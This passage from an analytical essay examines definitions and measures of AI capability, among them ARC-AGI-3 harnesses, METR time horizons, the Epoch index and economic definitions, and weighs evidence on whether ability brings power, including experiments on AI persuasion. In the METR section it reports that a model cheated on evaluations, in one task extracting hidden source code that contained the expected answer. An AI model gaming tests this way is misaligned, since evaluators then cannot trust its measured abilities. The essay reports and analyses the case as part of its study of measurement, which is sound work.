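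This definition doesn't mention power, and it corrects for one advantage of wealth. A rich company can pay for 20 million practice games, but the definition counts that practice against the company's system.

The correction makes the definition less useful for judging danger, because a system that needed ten billion attempts to learn hacking can break into a bank just as well as one that needed ten. The problem is clearest for a system that has stopped learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) uses a related measure, which divides the useful structure a system gains by the physical work it expends. A trained system that learns nothing new has an efficiency of zero on this measure, but it could still be the best hacker in the world, and the paper notes that its intelligence isn't zero.

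Chollet's definition also requires someone to choose its scope. He thinks we should compare general AI with human intelligence and assume that both have similar basic knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the tests built on his definition rely on one class of abstract puzzle, so they may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

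### Hitting small targets

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) ranks all possible outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, then finds what share are at least as good as the one the agent brought about. The smaller that share, the more optimisation power the agent has shown. For example, if there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and the agent gets its fourth favourite, the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256. This is 8 bits of optimisation, since halving the possibilities eight times leaves 1/256 of them.

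By itself, this measure doesn't separate ability from resources. A president who wants a bridge built may get it with a phone call, while an equally able prisoner could not. In *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion, one contributor argues that the measure already accounts for limits on computing, because a system with too little memory to finish its calculations will achieve nothing. But then the score also rises when someone gives the system more memory.

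Yudkowsky has suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. This requires a common unit for money, soldiers and hours of computing. Even with such a unit, the same agent can get different scores with different amounts of resources. Suppose a system achieves 10 bits of optimisation with $1,000 and 20 bits with $1 million. Its score per dollar is 500 times lower with the larger budget. It is safer to give every agent the same resources and compare what they achieve.

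Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency important, but a separate question. Their view seems right for judging danger, because people need to know what a system could do with the resources it is likely to have.

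### What counts as part of the system

All these measures require someone to decide where the system ends and its equipment begins. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) shows how much can depend on this decision. ARC Prize runs a series of tests based on Chollet's definition. In the latest, ARC-AGI-3, a system plays unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with human players, which measures how much experience it needs.

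OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

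OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a large difference too.

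*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also admits that its earlier coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by about 55 points. The other 37 points of the gap come from comparing different harnesses.

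In Harding and Sharadin's sense, a model has a general ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, so the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do. A person would also play badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move. But the Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and ARC Prize now reports both results.

In a third harness, Astra could run its own code. It wrote a program to solve mazes, then others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no such tools. Yet Astra wrote the programs itself, so we could also count them as part of its skill. No discovery about the model will settle whether to count them, so evaluators have to decide and state which tools they included, even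 for abstract games that give nobody power.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The games have fixed rules, so a system that has worked out how a patrol moves can rely on that pattern for the rest of the game, whereas a bank's security staff would change their routine after the first break-in.

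## Measures of capability set by human performance or by statistics

Most people want to know whether AI could do their jobs or break into their bank, and they can't learn much about either from scores on abstract games. Some other measures are closer to real work and are still defined without reference to power. They compare AI systems with people, or use statistics to combine many tests into one number. Anyone rewriting Carlsmith's first premise without the word "power" would probably start with one of these.

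### Full automation

Full automation, the threshold Carlsmith prefers, resembles one that the research group AI Impacts uses in its surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells them to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it. In a 2023 survey, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was a 50% chance by 2047. For machines that could carry out every occupation, the date was 2116, so the inconsistency that Carlsmith noticed in an earlier survey remains.

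Legg and Hutter had to decide how much weight to give each environment. A standard of "every task" avoids that decision, because a system that beats people at everything beats them under any weighting. Carlsmith's "roughly any task" loses some of this advantage because it allows exceptions. One system might be able to do everything except make sandwiches, and another everything except plan a war. Someone would then have to decide whether the inability to plan a war matters more.

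Full automation is a threshold rather than a score, and the systems of late 2026 don't meet it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October estimate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%.

The definition fails the test of changing only the world because it includes the words "more cheaply". Suppose a system does a day's bookkeeping better than any bookkeeper and costs $80 to run, while a bookkeeper costs $150. If a chip shortage triples the price of computing, the same system costs $240 and no longer does the work more cheaply. It could also meet the definition in Zurich and fail it in Dhaka, because wages differ.

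Price is distinct from power, but the two can have the same causes. The shortage might have come from an export ban or from a rival buying up the chips. We could fix the prices at a certain date or delete "more cheaply" from the definition. Deleting it wouldn't take much away from Carlsmith's argument, because cost could be considered under premise 2, which is about the incentives to build and deploy these systems.

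### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests. A statistical method called factor analysis groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The list therefore comes from patterns in human test scores, not from anyone's view of which skills are useful or dangerous.

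Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system's score is the total:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
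| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

It is unclear how much higher the best systems of late 2026 would score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, who, it notes, left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. They did so to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

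Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed even if it could not retain anything new between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the ten domains but compares many ways of averaging them, some of which penalise a weak domain much more. For example, GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is zero because the model scored nothing for storing memories.

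This definition nearly passes the test of whether a model's measured capability stays the same when only the world changes. One example question for general knowledge is who the president of the United States is, so a model without internet access could lose marks after an election. The standard of a well-educated adult could also drift as education changes. But neither problem has much to do with power, and a tester could remove both by fixing a date for the questions and the comparison group.

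The definition leaves out power, so the score is a poor measure of danger. Its standard is a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults have no prospect of taking over a country. The score also stops at human level. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proved important new theorems would score no higher in it. A system could be better at hacking than any human and still lose 20 points because it can't hear or store memories. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, the definition also excludes autonomous agency and doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and say that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

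### The length of a task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

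METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on each task several times and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for METR's main method:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the system succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and log is the natural logarithm. Each system has its own α and β. A higher α means a more capable system, and a higher β means its success falls faster as tasks get longer.

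Suppose that t is in minutes and that a system has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6. Its chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when log₂(t) is 7, so its time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its chance of success is about 86% at 16 minutes and about 35% at 256 minutes. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which for this system would be about 26 minutes. A system with a time horizon of about two hours may therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person about 26 minutes.

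The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the system works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and the chance varies from task to task. On tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

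### Whose hours?

The time horizon depends on the people METR hires. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they probably take longer than someone who works on it every day. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no valid time from such attempts and used an expert's figure instead.

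If better tools made every programmer twice as fast while the AI system stayed the same, the system would solve the same tasks as before. But each task would take programmers half as long, so the system's time horizon would fall from 128 minutes to 64. The measure would fail the test because it changes with human skill, even though it doesn't depend on power. METR can fix this by keeping the original times.

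A longer time horizon doesn't always mean a proportionate gain in capability either. Nguyen and Fithian used data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, rather than assuming the relationship, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

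The choice of tasks matters more for the question of power. METR's tasks mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that METR assembled the original set to indicate whether AI could assist in AI research, and that a computer could score every task. People worry about AI that speeds up AI research partly because it might give someone, or some system, a decisive lead. A concern about power therefore influenced the choice of tasks, even though power isn't a term in the formula. If METR had worried mainly about propaganda, it would have needed a different set of tasks, and the same systems might have had much shorter or longer time horizons. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

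A model's time horizon also depends on how METR weights the tasks. Many belong to families of similar tasks, and each task in a large family counts for less so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Each model's time horizon changed somewhat, though most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

### Running out of long tasks

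In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The formula can produce a number of any size, but the point where the curve crosses 50% is hard to locate if the system succeeds at nearly every task in the set.

A month later, METR (2026) had a different problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software for running agents. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such cases. Extracting the code arguably shows skill, of the kind that makes people worry about hacking, but METR set out to measure a different skill.

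*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

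Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week therefore doesn't mean that Astra can do whatever a professional can do in a week.

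### One number from many tests

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids human time altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A simple average wouldn't work, because most models have taken only some of the tests, and some tests are much harder than others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a statistical model that deals with both problems:

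score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense, to 0 and its α to 1. They estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The formula then predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an invented harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 3, it predicts 6% and 61%, so this benchmark would separate the two models much better.

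In practice, Ho and colleagues worked backwards from actual scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and looked for the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that together came closest to reproducing them. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models have scores on some of the benchmarks used for each.

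Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The scale is arbitrary, but each number on it corresponds to an expected score on every benchmark. GPT-5 mini, for example, has about 142 at its medium setting. In Epoch's data, it scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

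The index also changes when only the world changes, because Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model as new results arrive. An old system's value may therefore shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. This is a fault in the measuring instrument, and people can avoid it by comparing systems within a single edition of the index.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number can't fully capture what AI models can do. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark that includes images. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised system may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. A system can meet Carlsmith's definition by excelling at hacking alone, so using a high index value as the threshold in premise 1 could exclude a system that meets the definition.

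Epoch has to choose the benchmarks before statistics can set their weights. It looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists five groups of them: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. If researchers had spent the past five years building tests of diplomacy instead of tests of coding, "general capability" would be a somewhat different quantity.

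The index closely tracks METR's time horizon. In the study by Ho and colleagues, capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would multiply GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by about 10.6, to roughly 24 hours, which is the same order of magnitude as the work week that The Information reported. This agreement suggests that the two measures capture something real. It is weaker evidence about persuasion or strategy, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

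### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition selects tasks by what people will pay for. It falls between the neutral definitions and Carlsmith's, because money is a resource and counts as power in his wide sense.

Many economically valuable tasks also confer power. Scientific research, engineering and business strategy pay well and are among Carlsmith's examples. But office cleaning is economically valuable and gives cleaners hardly any control over anyone. Planning a coup could give someone a great deal of power, though it isn't a normal part of the economy. A system could meet the charter's definition by being better than people at most ordinary jobs and still be bad at planning a coup.

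Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work also depends on how jobs are weighted. An economy might have 60 cleaners who each earn $20,000 a year and 40 engineers who each earn $100,000. A system that outperforms only the engineers outperforms people at 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 77% of the wages. The system is therefore AGI if jobs are weighted by wages, but not if they are weighted by number of workers.

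The definition fails the test of changing only the world. Suppose a company releases a system that translates better than any human, almost for free. People stop paying much for translation, so it becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work, and the system's skill at it counts for less. If machines kept taking over tasks, valuable work might increasingly consist of whatever they still couldn't do. OpenAI could prevent this by naming a year, as Carlsmith does with "today's world".

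The charter gives no method for computing a score, which leaves room for disagreement about the systems of late 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that people may look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as when AGI was created. Results from a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest otherwise. The benchmark gives agents realistic tasks in 11 fields, with a limit of eight hours per task. Tamindir's Turkish report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* states that Claude Opus 5.5 came first in November but completed only 12% of the tasks, while Astra completed 9.6% and every model scored zero in law.

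These low scores partly reflect the developers' safety filters. When SemiAnalysis left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the fields where the filters intervened, Astra moved into first place. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the full ranking measures something closer to deployment-specific ability than to general ability. The benchmark's designers were also open about choosing fields for their commercial value. They left out government, property and insurance because they expect AI's first large revenues to come from the sectors with the highest returns. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure skill in government, which might lead most directly to power over people.

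### What is easy to check

Developers need to score thousands of attempts, so they prefer tasks with answers a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut problems over messier real work. OpenAI's figures give his argument some support. OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon on that work is probably under three hours, compared with about a week for Astra on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so how easily answers can be checked may not explain the whole gap. Success rates also vary within OpenAI's research, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

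The same bias affects what we can infer from these measures about performance on Carlsmith's power-granting tasks. A computer can check whether a program broke into another computer, so developers can easily train and test systems on hacking, but nobody can quickly check a ten-year political strategy. A high score on today's benchmarks is therefore better evidence that a system can hack than that it can plan how to run a country. Inferring skill at strategy from a general score requires a bridging premise, which METR's results on judgement give us reason to doubt.

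Evaluators can add tests for the skills they worry about, but then their concerns determine which tasks are measured. Epoch now publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, which includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out. The scoring is still statistical, but people want a separate score for hacking, and not for poetry, largely because of the harm hackers can do to them.

OpenAI has proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which doesn't require a list of tasks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare their models this way and use the results in shared safety standards.

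Perplexity passes the test of changing only the world, because a model's score on a fixed text stays the same. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses whatever later training adds. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and is far better at mathematics and coding. Results also depend on how each developer divides text into tokens and on which text the evaluator chooses. A model that predicts recipes very well and computer code badly would look much more capable on a collection of cookbooks than on a collection of software.

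## Evidence on whether capability brings power

Defining capability by exam scores, hours of human work or perplexity doesn't guarantee that capable systems will gain power, so we need evidence on whether they do. Evidence about people is plentiful, because psychologists have tested the abilities of millions of them and governments keep records of their later earnings and the offices they held. Evidence about AI is much thinner, and most of it comes from 2026.

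### Intelligence and success

Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reports his 2007 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies that followed people over time. He measured how closely intelligence test scores correlated with education, occupation and income. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.

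| Measure of success | Correlation with intelligence | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 59 | 84,828 |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 45 | 72,290 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 | 58,758 |

If all these quantities followed bell curves, someone more intelligent than 84% of people would typically have more education than 71% of them, but a higher income than only 58%. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that intelligence accounts for, which is about 31% for education, 18% for occupation and 4% for income. In the invented example where power depended equally on intelligence, charisma, ambition and luck, the share was 25%.

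Income is a resource rather than power, but Strenze also lists meta-analyses of outcomes that are closer to influence over people. Intelligence correlated at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, 0.10 with popularity among its members and 0.07 with success in negotiations. The negotiation figure comes from only five studies with 862 people.

Strenze describes three possible reasons why intelligence test scores predict success: intelligent people may be better at solving problems in life, children with rich and educated parents may do better both in tests and afterwards, or colleges and employers may select people by their scores. Parental income predicts a person's own income as well as intelligence does, with a correlation of 0.20, but intelligence still predicts success among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes. Strenze concludes that ability and background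 each have their own effect.

To the extent that high test scores bring success by getting people into schools and jobs, the correlation between scores and success is weak evidence about AI, because a model that passes a medical school's entrance exam doesn't get a place there.

### Chief executives and politicians

People who run companies and cities control people and resources. Sweden used to test nearly every man for military service at about 18, usually long before he could have held such a position. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test scores of 1.3 million men to company records from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men were chief executives during those years.

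The military gave each man a written test of cognitive ability. Psychologists also interviewed him and scored his noncognitive ability, which included persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored above 83% of men in cognitive ability and above 92% in noncognitive ability. He was also taller than 74% of men. Fewer than a fifth of these chief executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

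When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, the median head of a large company scored higher than 95% of men. But for every head of a large company, there were more than 100 men in corporate management who scored higher than that median and didn't run a large company during the seven years studied. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

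Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" may be too strong, since the heirs who ran family firms scored lower than other chief executives, and an heir can get the job by birth.

These results partly contradict Patel, who suspected that extreme power might correlate less with skill at abstract concepts than with height. In predicting which men became chief executives, Adams and colleagues gave cognitive ability a weight of 31% and height a weight of 12%. Noncognitive ability got 58%, so Patel seems right that other abilities matter more. A chief executive's power also falls far short of the extreme power Patel had in mind.

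*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study men who stood for office in Sweden. Cognitive scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament. On average, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the population mean and members of parliament 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, those averages are higher than the scores of about 75% and 80% of people, respectively.

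Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings to check whether politicians get higher cognitive scores only because they come from privileged families. The gap between politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, which makes family background a poor explanation for most of the difference. This doesn't prove that ability caused the politicians' success, because siblings can differ in ambition too.

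Even so, the highest scorers weren't the most powerful people. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the professions Dal Bó and colleagues compared, and lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored mayors. Members of parliament scored higher than mayors too, although Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Sweden is a stable democracy whose voters say they want competent politicians. Rulers elsewhere may owe their positions to different skills, and Dal Bó and colleagues warn against applying their findings to the rest of the world.

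### The highest incomes

Cognitive ability might stop mattering for pay among top earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages and military cognitive test scores of 59,000 Swedish men. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men who earned just less than them.

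The researchers also found that differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to ability (Linköping University, 2023). The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck and social background probably matter a great deal at the top, but cautions that the study covered only cognitive skills, and only among men in Sweden.

Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish records and found no plateau. Average cognitive scores rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. The average was at about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, about the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for men in the top 1%. Terviö called the reason for the difference from Sweden a mystery.

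He then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to compare Finland with Norway, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country. Cowen (2024), in *IQ matters more at the very top*, quotes their finding that the top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than median earners. According to the longer extract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, ability rises most steeply among the highest earners in both countries, and men with the lowest scores are almost absent from that group.

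The disagreement is mostly about the shape of the curve relating scores to pay. In all three countries, the best-paid men scored roughly one standard deviation above average or middling earners. A score one standard deviation above the mean is good but common, since about one person in six scores at least that high.

### Individuals and nations

Ability might matter more for groups than for the individuals in them. Patel's post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site relays a claim by the economist Garett Jones that a person's intelligence correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average intelligence correlates strongly with how well the nation does. The proposed explanation is that people benefit from each other's intelligence, because more intelligent societies may save more, cooperate more and find it easier to organise large projects such as building semiconductors.

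If cooperation is what turns ability into power, AI systems whose copies cooperate easily might gain much more from their abilities than individual people do.

But the national data are far weaker than the Scandinavian records. Much of this research relies on figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen began publishing in *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002). They had test results for 81 countries and estimated about 100 others from neighbouring countries. Critics say many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies of sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and estimated the average IQ at about 82, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Wicherts and colleagues also questioned whether the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe.

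Even good data would leave the direction of cause and effect unclear, because rich countries can afford the schooling, food and health care that help people do well in tests. National averages can also change too quickly for genes to explain. Terviö's figures imply that the average score of Finnish conscripts rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points, between men born in 1962 and men born in the mid-1970s. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann have found that countries with higher scores in international school tests also tend to have faster economic growth. Their finding doesn't rely on Lynn and Vanhanen's data, but it is still a correlation across a few dozen countries that differ in many other ways. Jones's claim is therefore plausible but poorly established.

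### From people to machines

The modest correlations among people could make us underestimate how much power capability would give a machine. People differ from each other in ability much less than a machine might differ from all of them, and a correlation looks weaker when one of the quantities hardly varies. A commenter on Patel's post asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably couldn't, but a study that only compared presidents with each other wouldn't show this.

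We can calculate how much the range matters. Suppose ability and income have a correlation of r, and we then study a group in which ability varies k times as widely. If the same straight-line relationship continues and everything else that affects income varies as much as before, the new correlation is:

r′ = k × r / √(k² × r² + 1 − r²)

With r = 0.2 and k = 10, the new correlation is about 0.9, so the relationship would account for about 80% of the variation in income instead of 4%.

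But we have no good reason to assume the straight line continues beyond the human range. The Swedish and Finnish results differ on whether it flattens or steepens even within that range, so guesses about what happens far outside it aren't very reliable.

The human evidence could also make us overestimate what capability would do for a machine. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in Sweden cognitive scores correlate at 0.34 with leadership scores. Some of intelligent people's success may therefore come from other abilities they often have. A model that excels at mathematics may have none of them. Intelligent people can also own property, sign contracts and stand for election, which a machine can do only through people who act for it or whom it deceives. We therefore can't predict much about AI from these correlations, whether weak or strong.

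### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many tasks, including forecasting and persuasion, the outcome depends so much on chance that nobody can do much better than a skilled human. In a passage that a reader quotes on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

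*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their essay, says these predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. The forecasting prediction looks doubtful. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, runs a seasonal tournament called the Metaculus Cup, and in 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. One win could be partly luck, since a tournament has a limited number of questions and several AI systems may take part. Beating individuals is also easier than beating a trained team with good tools. Even so, the win is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI forecasters will stay well behind the best people.

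Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes people who claim to be making money from AI forecasts. One reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction, and doing about as well on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket. The essay accepts these claims but acknowledges that any one of them could be luck. Such anecdotes are weak evidence, because people who lost money have less reason to talk about it.

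If the claims are true, some of these systems have made money by forecasting well, though the money belongs to the people who run them. The profits may not last, because once enough traders use equally good forecasters, prices will already reflect their forecasts.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how many points further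 AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the humans a good chance. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them also received coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This improved their results by one point, which could have been chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, and nobody's was as high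 as the AI's average.

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it wrote more. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims also changed people's minds more, and the number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did.

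This undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for their prediction, because faster writing wouldn't have helped if the debaters had been close to the limit of what anyone could achieve. But it also suggests that people might catch up by working in teams, since several debaters sharing one conversation could write faster than one. Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mentioned teams, and these experiments pitted AI against individuals.

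The fourth experiment measured behavior rather than opinions. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

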